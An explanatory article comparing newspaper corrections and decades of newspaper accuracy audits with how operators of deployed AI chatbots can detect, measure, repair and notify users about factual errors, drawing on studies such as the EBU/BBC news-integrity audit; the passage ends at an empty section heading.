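# What newspaper corrections teach about finding and fixing errors in deployed AI systems

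## How newspaper corrections compare with fixing a deployed AI system

A newspaper correction is a published statement that something the paper printed was wrong, usually with the right information included. Researchers have studied the errors behind these corrections since the 1930s, mostly through accuracy audits, in which they sample published stories and ask informed people to mark the mistakes. These people are usually the news sources, the people a story quotes or describes, who know its subject firsthand.

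Operators of generative AI systems now have a similar job, because they have to decide what to do about errors that users run into after release. A generative system is software, such as a chatbot, that composes new text in reply to a request. Its operator is the organization that runs it for users and can change it. Even leading systems still sometimes give false information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on AI risks.

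Newspapers have been finding and fixing errors for much longer than AI developers, and their record is poor. *Let's Talk*, by the journalism scholar Scott Maier in Nieman Reports, describes an audit of 22 US newspapers in which news sources found at least one error in over 59 percent of local news and feature stories. Only about one in ten of the sources who found errors told the paper. When Maier followed up 1,220 stories with factual errors, he found published corrections for 23.

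### What a newspaper correction is

When most news was read in print, newspapers ran a box listing the mistakes in the previous day's edition. Today an editor usually changes the online story and adds a note at the top or bottom, as Burch explains in *What happens when a mistake is made?* (2025). The Associated Press tells its journalists to label these notes as corrections and not to use softer words like "recasts" and "fixes". At The New York Times, an editor who catches a mistake seconds after publication still has to label the change. News organizations disagree about whether a correction should repeat the mistake. The Times and The Wall Street Journal repeat it so that readers can judge how much it mattered, while Reuters tends to leave it out.

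Correction requests come from many kinds of people. Greg Brock, who oversaw corrections at the Times, describes in Nieman Reports' *21st Century Muckrakers* a bride who wrote in on the morning of her wedding because the paper had misspelled her fiancé's surname, in the headline and again in the announcement. Her father wrote that afternoon because the announcement had also called him her "late father", an error she had missed. Other requests came from bloggers and from people searching an online archive that goes back to 1851.

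Somebody then has to rule on each request. At the Times, that was Brock. He refused a divorced reader's request to amend a 1992 wedding notice because the notice was accurate when it ran, but he added notes to old stories about felony charges if the person charged could document that the authorities had dropped them. The Guardian has had a separate readers' editor since 1997, when Ian Mayes took up the post and invented its title, according to Press Gazette. Elsewhere the decision often falls to the reporter's own editor. Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices*, a guide from New York University, advises journalists to tell their editor at once, find out whether there was an error, and let the person who complained know if there was none.

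Corrections deal mainly with factual errors, such as a wrong name, date or number, which someone can check. They are poorly suited to subjective errors, which are faults of judgement such as an omission or a wrong emphasis in text that may be literally true. The Times typically handles subjective errors with an editor's note, which can take days or even months to appear, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

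In a 2013 memo that the journalism institute Poynter (2013) published, three top editors of The Washington Post told staff to correct online stories by both revising the text and appending a correction. The revision helps future readers, while the appended note helps people who read the earlier version and come back to the story. Few will come back, and *Fixing our mistakes, in public* (News Co/Lab, 2020) reports that most outlets have no dedicated corrections page where those readers might look.

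A repair is a change to an AI system meant to stop an error from recurring. A correction notice is a message telling readers or users that something they read earlier was wrong. The two need separate names because one can happen without the other much more easily with AI systems than with newspapers.

### How an AI system produces an answer, and where an operator can change it

The core of a chatbot is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights by running billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, then train it further, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. What the model has learned about a city's officials, for example, is spread across the weights, so there is no entry for a job title that someone could correct directly.

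When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The software usually picks partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

Users deal with more than the model, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An operator can therefore make changes in four places.

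The quickest fix is usually to change the instructions, a standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Adding a line may take only minutes, but a line for every known error would soon make the text unmanageable. If the system searches the web or a database before it answers, the operator can remove a bad page from the search sources or add a good one. Filters can block a user's request or a finished answer, which stops a wrong answer but doesn't supply the correct one.

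The operator may also be able to train the model further. This can correct errors in the model's weights, but it costs more and may alter unrelated answers. Nobody would repeat the entire initial training to fix one fact, since that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some operators cannot change the model at all. A shop's customer service chatbot, for instance, may run on another company's AI.

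### The chain from error to prevention

For an error to be over and done with, in print or in a chatbot, seven things have to happen.

1. Someone or something makes the error: a reporter writes it, or a system generates it.
2. Someone notices it, which takes a person who knows better or has a reason to check.
3. That person reports it to the publisher or operator.
4. The publisher or operator accepts that it is an error.
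5. The publisher fixes the text, or the operator repairs the system.
6. The publisher or operator tells the people whom the error misled.
7. The publisher or operator makes sure that the error does not come back.

Some errors are lost at every step, and the losses multiply. In a hypothetical case where people notice half of all errors and report a tenth of those, and the operator accepts half of the reports, 2.5 percent of the errors reach the repair step. The order of the steps can vary. An operator that audits its own answers can find errors without waiting for a report, and it can warn users before a repair is ready.

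### A wrong job title, in print and in a chatbot

Suppose a city newspaper calls Dana Whitlock the director of the water department when she is the deputy director. The reporter took the title from a faulty press release. Whitlock sees the story that morning and emails the reporter, who tells the editor, who checks the department's staff list. By noon the newspaper has corrected the title online and added a note at the bottom of the story acknowledging the error. It prints a two-line correction the next day. The reporter throws out the press release so that the next story won't repeat the mistake. The whole process takes a day, and the only real uncertainty is whether Whitlock will report the error.

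Now a resident with a flooded basement asks a chatbot who handles damage claims at the water department. The chatbot names Whitlock and calls her the director. The resident has no reason to doubt this and sends her the claim. Neither Whitlock nor anyone else besides the resident sees the chatbot's answer, so the chain ends at the second step.

It might go better if a clerk in the department happens to ask the same question, sees the wrong title and presses the thumbs-down button. The operator then receives a negative rating, perhaps with no explanation. An employee asks the system the question twice, gets the right title both times, and wonders whether there is an error at all. This employee keeps looking, discovers that the system sometimes draws on the faulty press release, and removes that page from the search sources.

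That is a repair, but the operator has not sent the resident a correction notice, so the resident hears nothing and the claim is still on the wrong desk. The operator also doesn't know yet whether the repair works. Someone has to ask the question again in other wordings, and again after the next change of model, because the model may also have learned the wrong title in training.

Specialists who collect reports of AI failures have their own vocabulary for this. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a design for a shared reporting form, define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. (A hazard or a vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident;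 safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second.)

The chatbot's tendency to overstate Whitlock's job title is a flaw, if accuracy is one of the operator's implicit policies. If the misdirected claim missed its deadline, that would be an incident. The distinction matters because many existing AI reporting schemes accept only some of these categories. A newspaper corrects a wrong title whether or not the error harmed anyone, but a scheme limited to harmful incidents would reject most reports of wrong job titles.

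### Where the comparison breaks down

A newspaper story is public and every reader sees the same words, so one reader who knows the facts can catch an error for everyone. A chatbot's answers are private, and they vary with the wording of the question and with chance.

In January 2026, Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, after The Guardian reported misleading summaries about liver tests. Google removed them for the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a close variant, but reporters who tried a different wording, "LFT reference range", still got a summary at first, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Google told Gizmodo, for *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information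 "not inaccurate". It declined to comment on individual removals, as TechSpot reported, and gave no public account of what had changed.

The operator of a deployed AI system may also have far more errors to handle than a newspaper does. The Guardian received nearly 30,000 complaints in the year to March 2015 and published 2,604 corrections, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections* (2015). That is about 80 complaints a day, which a small office can read. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users and received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, as Madhyamam reported in *ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion prompts daily*. By July 2026, OpenAI counted more than a billion active users across its models, CTV News reported. If one answer in a thousand had contained an error at the 2025 volume, ChatGPT would have given about 2.5 million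 wrong answers a day. An operator cannot handle that many one at a time, so it has to sort them into error types, which are groups of wrong answers with the same content or cause, and repair each type as one item.

A printed error is also the same for everyone who reads the story, and once the editor has corrected Whitlock's title, it is right for every later reader. A model can get the title wrong in only some of its answers, and a repair may reduce that fraction without bringing it to zero. This makes errors hard to confirm. If the chatbot is wrong one time in five, and each try is independent, an employee who asks five times has a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of seeing only right answers. The employee would need 14 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. After a repair that cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, the employee would need about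 300 tries.

By repairing an AI system, an operator can prevent more errors, month after month, than a newspaper can by changing a single news story. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask about Whitlock. If one answer in five is wrong, 200 of them get the wrong title each month, and after the repair only 10 do. But the repair doesn't help the 200 people misled last month, who still think she is the director. A newspaper can't find the readers it misled because it has no record of who read page four. An operator that keeps conversations on file could in principle trace the people who got the wrong answer, though searching private conversations for that purpose raises its own problems.

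The comparison is weakest on the question of who knows the facts. Whitlock knows her own title, and newspaper audits depend on people like her. Many AI answers, such as a normal range for a liver test or a summary of a tax rule, don't describe a person who could check them. A specialist could, but the user generally asked because they didn't know the answer. Even when an answer does describe a real person, that person may learn of it only after it has harmed them. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google for $1.5m, alleging that an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. He lost a concert over it, according to *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI failures. If a newspaper had printed the same claim, MacIsaac or someone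 who knew him would probably have read it that morning.

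## How newspaper accuracy studies work and what they found

Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, published the first accuracy audit in 1936. He clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in them, asking what was wrong. The published results cover 591 stories, and the people in them found errors in 46 percent. They complained most often about meaning, then about wrong names and titles, according to Porlezza's *Accuracy in Journalism* (2019), a review of the field. Many respondents said they had seen the same errors in earlier articles.

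Most later researchers copied the method, largely because it is simple. A researcher who knows nothing about a city's water department can still audit a story about it by asking someone who works there to check it.

### How an audit works

The largest and best-documented audit is the study of 22 US newspapers that Maier ran with fellow journalism scholar Philip Meyer in the early 2000s. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the procedure. Researchers clipped every locally produced story with a byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They skipped sports, columns, reviews and editorials. For each story, they sent a four-page questionnaire to one news source, the first person in the text who had witnessed the event or taken part in it. The source marked any factual and subjective errors by type and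 rated the severity of each on a 7-point scale.

The researchers collected all 400 stories before sending out any questionnaires. Otherwise a source might have mentioned the survey to a reporter, and reporters who know that someone is checking their work may take more care than usual.

Suppose the researchers had clipped the story that called Dana Whitlock the director of the water department. Whitlock would tick "job title wrong" and perhaps rate it a 3. If the story failed to mention that her department had already fixed the burst main, she might also tick "essential information missing". But she probably wouldn't notice a wrong damage estimate that the reporter got from an insurer. An audit that asks only one source per story can easily miss errors in the parts that source knows nothing about.

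Sources can also overreport errors. Some mark things that are merely unwelcome, and reporters dispute most of the errors that sources claim. William Blankenburg, who audited two West Coast dailies in the late 1960s, found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) cites a study in which sources found errors in 42 percent of the stories that relied on them alone and 52 percent of those that also drew on other people. Some of that gap may reflect real errors, but some probably reflects annoyance at what the other people said.

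### Separating facts from judgements

Charnley asked in the same questionnaire whether the paper had misspelled the source's name and whether it had taken the source's comments out of context, according to Poynter (2012). Fred Berry, who studied three San Francisco Bay Area dailies in 1967, began to count such factual and subjective errors separately.

Tillinghast's audit of two San Jose newspapers in 1980 found both factual and subjective errors. One source pointed out a factual error, a loss reported as $250,000 that was really $2.5 million. A judge who had blocked a city's ban on some fireworks reported a subjective error, which no record could settle. The judge agreed that the article about the ruling was accurate and the quotes correct, but objected that its tone suggested indifference to the fire hazard.

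Errors in headlines and quotations are hard to classify as factual or subjective. Berry counted misquotes as factual errors and faulty headlines as subjective ones, while Blankenburg thought neither fitted easily in either class. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, examined individual claims of misquotation and classed them as subjective, because most turned out to be about judgement. Maier later counted both misquotes and wrong headlines as factual, with a separate subjective category for distorted quotes. Tillinghast estimated that between half and two-thirds of the errors in five earlier studies were matters of judgement, depending on how misquotes are classified.

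### Seventy years of results

Maier reported on 14 of the 22 newspapers in *Accuracy Matters*, a 2005 paper. Researchers had sent out 4,800 stories and got 3,287 back, a response rate of 68 percent. That took some persistence: an email invitation, a reminder postcard and up to three questionnaires for people who didn't answer. Tillinghast had managed 54 percent. (Fourteen papers at 400 stories each would make 5,600, but some cities had two papers in the study. Slate reports that the Detroit Free Press and the Philadelphia Inquirer supplied only 200 stories each.)

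The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces a table from Maier's paper that lists the main studies up to that time. Some of the years in the table are when the fieldwork was done, not when the study was published.

| Investigator | Year | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
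| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl write that this research shows error rates rising. Stray thinks the rates have held about steady, which seems the safer reading. The studies looked at very different papers. Charles Brown's low figure, for instance, comes from 42 Oklahoma weeklies, whose reporters had more time than those on a daily. The researchers also didn't all sort errors the same way.

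The share of stories with errors also depends on story length. In San Jose, sources found errors in 40 percent of stories under 10 inches long and in 63 percent of those over 20 inches. A paper that prints longer stories will look worse on this measure even if its sentences are just as reliable, and so would a chatbot that gives longer answers.

Error rates also vary by subject, but not consistently. Tillinghast cites studies that found between 2.16 and 6.2 errors per story in science and other specialist stories, compared with 0.75 to 1.5 in general news. But in San Jose the specialist stories, mostly about education and transport, had the lowest error rate. Sources found errors in 32 percent of them, compared with nearly 63 percent of general interest stories.

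Maier's 61 percent is the share of stories with a factual error, a subjective error, or both. Sources found factual errors in 48 percent of the stories and subjective errors in 46.5 percent, so about a third of all the stories had both kinds and about 13 percent had only subjective errors.

People often confuse the share of stories with any error and the share with factual errors. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) gives 61 percent as the share with factual inaccuracies, but the correct figure is 48 percent. A table in Porlezza's review puts Maier's 61 percent for any error next to 60 percent for Swiss newspapers, which counts only factual errors. The Swiss rate of factual errors is 12 points higher than the US rate, but the table makes the two countries look about level.

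Maier gives another figure, 59 percent for all 22 papers, which comes from the wider project with Meyer. That project had completed surveys in 20 cities by April 2004, according to Carolina Data Desk's *Status Report* (2004). Meyer also separated factual from subjective errors differently, so the two men's published rates differ somewhat.

### The same audit in Switzerland and Italy

Almost all of this research was American until Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the US audit on five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy. Between May and December 2008 they sent 200 stories from each paper to the stories' sources, each with a six-page questionnaire, and never surveyed the same source twice. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60 percent of the stories they returned and Italian sources in 52 percent. Rates for individual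 Swiss papers ranged only from 57 to 63 percent, compared with 42 to 57 percent for the US papers.

Severity in the table below is the average rating, where 1 is a minor error and 7 a major one.

| Type of error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
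| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Address wrong | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Essential information missing (subjective) | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Story sensationalised (subjective) | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |

The table leaves out several other types, such as wrong times, dates, locations and ages.

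None of these averages reaches 4, the middle of the scale. The Swiss sources minded most when the paper got their name wrong, and the Americans when it got an address wrong. Misquotes and bad headlines were the most common factual errors in both countries, but researchers disagree about how to classify them. Without them, the share of US stories in which sources found a factual error would fall from 48 percent to somewhere between 13 and 45 percent. The nine remaining kinds of error include wrong names, titles, dates and numbers. Wrong numbers alone appeared in 13 percent of stories, and the rates for all nine kinds add up to 45 percent, which would be the share if no story had more than one kind.

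Sources also rated the credibility of the story and the newspaper, and the more errors they saw, the lower they rated both. The correlation between the number of factual errors and the story's credibility was −0.45 in the US and −0.23 in Switzerland (0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect negative one). The correlation with the newspaper's credibility was weaker, at −0.24 and −0.17. The severity of subjective errors correlated most strongly with the story's credibility, at −0.62 and −0.49. Meyer's analysis of the US data also found subjective errors and inaccurate headlines the most damaging, according to the magazine AJR.

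These correlations come partly from the way they were measured. The same person marked the errors and rated the credibility, and the newspaper's credibility score included whether it was "accurate" and "factual". Someone who has just marked six errors is unlikely to rate the newspaper highly on those two items. A source who disliked the story for some other reason might also mark more errors and give lower credibility ratings.

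The Swiss sources found more errors than the American sources but trusted their papers more (5.5 versus 5.1 on a 7-point scale). Porlezza told Poynter that the Swiss sources seem to have marked more minor errors and recognized them as minor, and that many regional papers have no local competitor. Trust was a poor guide to the error rate, so an operator that judged a chatbot's accuracy by how much its users trusted it could be misled.

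### What the silent sources could change

All these rates cover only the stories whose sources replied. The share of all stories sent out that had factual errors would be lowest if the sources who never replied saw none, and highest if they saw one in every story.

In the US, 3,287 of 4,800 stories drew replies, and 48.2 percent of those, or about 1,584 stories, had factual errors. The error rate across all the stories would be 33 percent (1,584 stories) if none of the other 1,513 had errors, and 65 percent (3,097 stories) if all of them did.

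| Country | Stories sent | Replies | Factual error rate in replies | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8% | 93% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals the share of sources who didn't reply, so adding more stories would not narrow it. With 3,287 replies, the usual margin of error from random sampling is under 2 points either way, but it doesn't account for the third of sources who didn't reply.

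The extremes are unlikely. A milder assumption is that sources who didn't reply saw factual errors half as often as those who did. The rate would then be about 41 percent in the US, 45 percent in Switzerland and 30 percent in Italy, and the gap between Swiss and US papers would shrink from 12 points to about 4. Porlezza and colleagues found the 12-point gap statistically significant, but their test only addresses chance differences among the replies, not whether the people who replied were typical. They warn against concluding that Swiss papers are less accurate, and suggest that Swiss sources may be stricter.

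Sources who don't return the questionnaire could bias the published error rates in either direction. Someone with a grievance has more reason to fill it in, which would make the rates too high. But someone who thinks complaining is pointless may throw it away, as Porlezza and colleagues suspect happened in Italy.

The researchers call the Italian results exploratory, which is appropriate given the 15 percent response rate. After only 5 percent of the sources in a Sicilian paper replied, they replaced a second planned southern paper with one from Genoa. Unlike the US researchers, they had time for only one reminder. With so few responses, the true Italian rate could be almost anything, so the closeness of the 52 percent figure to the US one means very little.

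### Checking stories without asking the source

Around 1980, Kocher and Shaw proposed comparing stories with official records that the researcher chooses in advance. This avoids both the source's opinions and the problem of silent sources. A staff list would show whether the story got Whitlock's title right, but no official record shows what she told the reporter on the phone or whether the story left out something important. Most of what newspapers print has no such record, so a record check can cover only part of a story, probably the part that is easiest to get right.

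Another option is to have someone independent check the whole story. Researchers did this in Ireland in 2009, alongside a survey of news sources. They checked 54 newspaper items and found at least one error in 29 of them, or 54 percent. That is close to the rate sources report elsewhere, which is some evidence that sources don't wildly exaggerate, though not strong evidence, because with 54 items the margin of error is about 13 points either way. In the survey, only 3.4 percent of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

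Independent checking is slow. Stray suggests that one person in a newsroom could check a couple of stories a day, and estimates that checking 60 out of 1,000 stories a month would give the error rate to within about 10 percentage points. If the error rate were near 50 percent, the margin would be closer to 12 points. Either margin is too wide to detect a small improvement from one month to the next, though the figures become more useful over a year.

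Recent researchers have mostly looked for methods that computers can apply to large amounts of news. *Measuring Media Accuracy* (Soroka, 2023) introduces several. In one, Soroka and Christopher Wlezien searched US television transcripts from 1999 to 2020 for sentences about unemployment going up or down, then compared the monthly balance between the two with changes in the official rate. CNN and the three big broadcast networks followed the official rate more closely than Fox and MSNBC. In another, Kasper Welbers and colleagues matched The Guardian's coverage with a database of terrorist attacks and found far more coverage per attack in North America, Europe and Australia than elsewhere.

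Both methods can handle far more news than a mail survey, but they measure something else. A network's coverage can match changes in the unemployment rate over twenty years even if the network misspells a name every night. Both methods also require good existing data on the subject.

Large audits of the older kind seem to have become rare. The list of main studies in Porlezza's 2019 review ends with the Swiss and Italian one, whose questionnaires went out in 2008, and the US surveys were finished by 2004. Maier wrote in Nieman Reports that researchers had yet to measure how newsroom staff cuts and round-the-clock online publishing were affecting accuracy.

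## Measuring the error rate of an AI system in use

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the closest equivalent to a newspaper accuracy audit for chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Charnley had mailed stories to the people named in them to check, whereas the broadcasters asked four chatbots questions about the news and had journalists check the answers.

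### What the broadcasters did and found

In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Most broadcasters translated the questions, so the study covered 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to over 3,000 answers, but the published percentages are mostly based on 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

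The organizers hid the chatbots' names from the 271 journalists who rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact. The journalists marked each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, so later news couldn't make it wrong. Project teams then re-checked every significant issue, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the journalists missed.

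The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and serious accuracy problems, including misquotes, in 20 percent. The table gives the share of each chatbot's answers with significant issues, partly calculated from counts that EBU published. The "facts" column leaves out misquotes.

| Chatbot | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
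|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini did far worse than the others overall, yet it had the lowest rate of serious factual mistakes, though its lead over Perplexity could be chance. Its main problem was missing sources, or sources that didn't support its claims. Such answers are hard to check but may still be true. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45 to 34 percent. Both figures include sourcing problems, so neither is the share of answers that were factually wrong.

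Counting minor inaccuracies, 48 percent of the answers contained factual errors. Maier's news sources found factual errors in the same share of US newspaper stories. This doesn't show that chatbots are as accurate as newspapers, because Maier's figure includes misquotes and bad headlines, the texts differ in length, and a journalist checking an answer about tariffs lacks the firsthand knowledge of someone checking a story about their own department.

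The study has other limits. The 30 questions came from what people type into search engines, and the organizers favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, so the results don't show how often a chatbot is wrong about damage claims at a city water department. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks that normally keep chatbots off their websites, and asking the chatbots to use the broadcasters' sources may have changed the answers. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it relied on a satirical radio segment.

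The broadcasters were also judging the use of their own work. This helps, because a broadcaster knows what its article said, much as Whitlock knows what she told a reporter. But they are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they have an interest in the result. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 to 67 percent between broadcasters. The German broadcaster DW found 53 percent, according to its *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Some of that spread probably comes from differences in language and available sources, and some from how strict the judges were.

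Lastly, the results are old. By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45 percent figure in July 2026.

Only the BBC had tested the same chatbots before, in December 2024. In its tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance could explain a difference of about 8 points, so the 14-point fall looks real. The fall in serious accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 percent, could be chance. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots, so easier questions may partly explain even the larger fall.

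### Which answers to check

Unlike the broadcasters, an operator can see what people really ask. It can draw a random sample from a month of stored answers, giving each answer the same chance of selection. The judges should see the answer that the user saw, because a new answer to the same question might come from a newer version of the system or be generated without the earlier part of the conversation.

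The operator should also sample each product separately, even if two come from the same company. *Can you trust AI*, a test by the British consumer group Which?, found that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot performed differently.

A simple random sample contains few answers on rare but risky subjects. If 5 percent of questions are about health, a sample of 1,000 answers will include about 50 health answers. The operator could instead check 500 health answers and 500 others, then weight each group's error rate by its share of real use. Suppose the judges find errors in 12 percent of the health answers and 6 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 6, or 6.3 percent. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 9 percent.

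Outside researchers usually can't see stored conversations, so they write their own questions, which lets them choose ones with known answers. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, two researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that led to the original article in the top three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools still tended to offer wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Such answers take little judgement to mark, but few people use a chatbot to find the source of a paragraph they already have, so the results may not show how often the tools are wrong in ordinary use.

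Researchers can also ask the same question many times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Repetition helps researchers find errors that come and go, but 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate for everything people ask.

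Some researchers choose questions that are likely to produce errors. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. Most people's questions don't involve a current hoax, so the error rate in ordinary use could be much lower, or higher if the subjects are obscure.

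An operator can use written questions alongside its random sample, for instance to compare two versions of a system on the same material. It can also use a public set of questions, such as CitizenQuery-UK, a test on government information. Britain's Open Data Institute is releasing the test's code and data. But developers may train their models on a public set, and the scores then no longer reflect how the models handle new questions.

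### Who should judge them

Dana Whitlock is the best judge of whether an answer gets her title right, but perhaps not of whether the rest is correct, such as the deadline for damage claims. Most answers also don't describe anyone.

For those, the operator needs people who know the subject. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study in 15 countries, human experts scored eight chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on factuality, neutrality, balance and tone. Experts cost more than other judges, and each can cover only a narrow range of questions, so an operator whose users ask about everything would need many of them.

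Relying on users to find errors costs nothing, and users know what they wanted. They can often tell whether a recipe or computer code worked, but, like the resident with the flooded basement, they often can't spot a wrong fact.

Another AI model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models did poorly at fact-checking when they relied only on built-in knowledge. In 2026, the company Forum AI used models as judges in what it believes is the largest independent audit of chatbots on news. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the answers, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. Across all four, the rate on election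 questions was nearly 36 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Forum AI adjusted its judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. If the judges were wrong about a random 14 percent of answers, they would flag about 14 percent of the accurate ones, yet they flagged only 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers. Their mistakes must therefore be unevenly spread, and the 86 percent agreement rate isn't enough to determine whether the true error rate is above or below 30 percent. The large gaps between chatbots are probably more trustworthy than the rates themselves, as long as the judges treated all four chatbots alike.

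Whoever judges the answers, it helps to hide which version of the system gave them, as the broadcasters did. A judge who knows an answer comes from the new, supposedly improved version may go easier on it. A second person should independently judge some of the same answers. If the two often disagree, the instructions are probably too vague.

### What counts as an error, and how bad it is

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study, lists 38 ways a chatbot can fail, from invented quotes to an overconfident tone. An operator needs a shorter list and needs to settle a few things before the judges start.

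Measuring an error rate requires deciding what to compare each answer with. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot said the alliance had 30 members. This matched the 2023 CBC article it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and the number was 32. The answer should count as an error even though it matched its source, because the user now believes something false. The outdated article matters later, when the operator looks for the cause.

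The operator also has to choose between counting wrong answers and counting wrong claims. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, an earlier model, 0.8 percent of claims were incorrect but 5.8 percent of answers contained at least one major error, Aigazine reported. Both figures can be right because an answer contains many claims. If errors were independent, about seven claims per answer would be enough to explain the difference. The share of wrong answers is closer to what users experience, but it depends on answer length, as it does with newspaper stories, so an operator that tracks it over time should also record the average length.

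Refusals should be counted separately. The broadcasters left them out, which made little difference because chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. But an operator could lower its system's error rate by making it refuse difficult questions, and users would then get fewer useful answers.

Severity is harder to score. Newspaper sources rated errors from 1 to 7, while the broadcasters' judges only separated problems that could materially mislead from those that couldn't. In Forum AI's headline figure, all errors count equally, so a stock price off by a few dollars counts the same as Gemini's statement that premiums for some Arkansas health insurance would rise by 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent.

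An operator can rate the severity of errors on a three-level scale. A minor error wouldn't change what a sensible user does, a misleading error could, and a severe error could lead to injury, a large financial loss, legal trouble or damage to someone's reputation. The judge should rate each error in light of the conversation. Getting Whitlock's title wrong is a minor error if the user is curious about the city government, but a misleading one if the user is about to send in a claim. Judges should also record factual and subjective errors separately. Otherwise, a judge who is stricter about tone could make the factual error rate look higher.

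### Protecting the people whose conversations are in the sample

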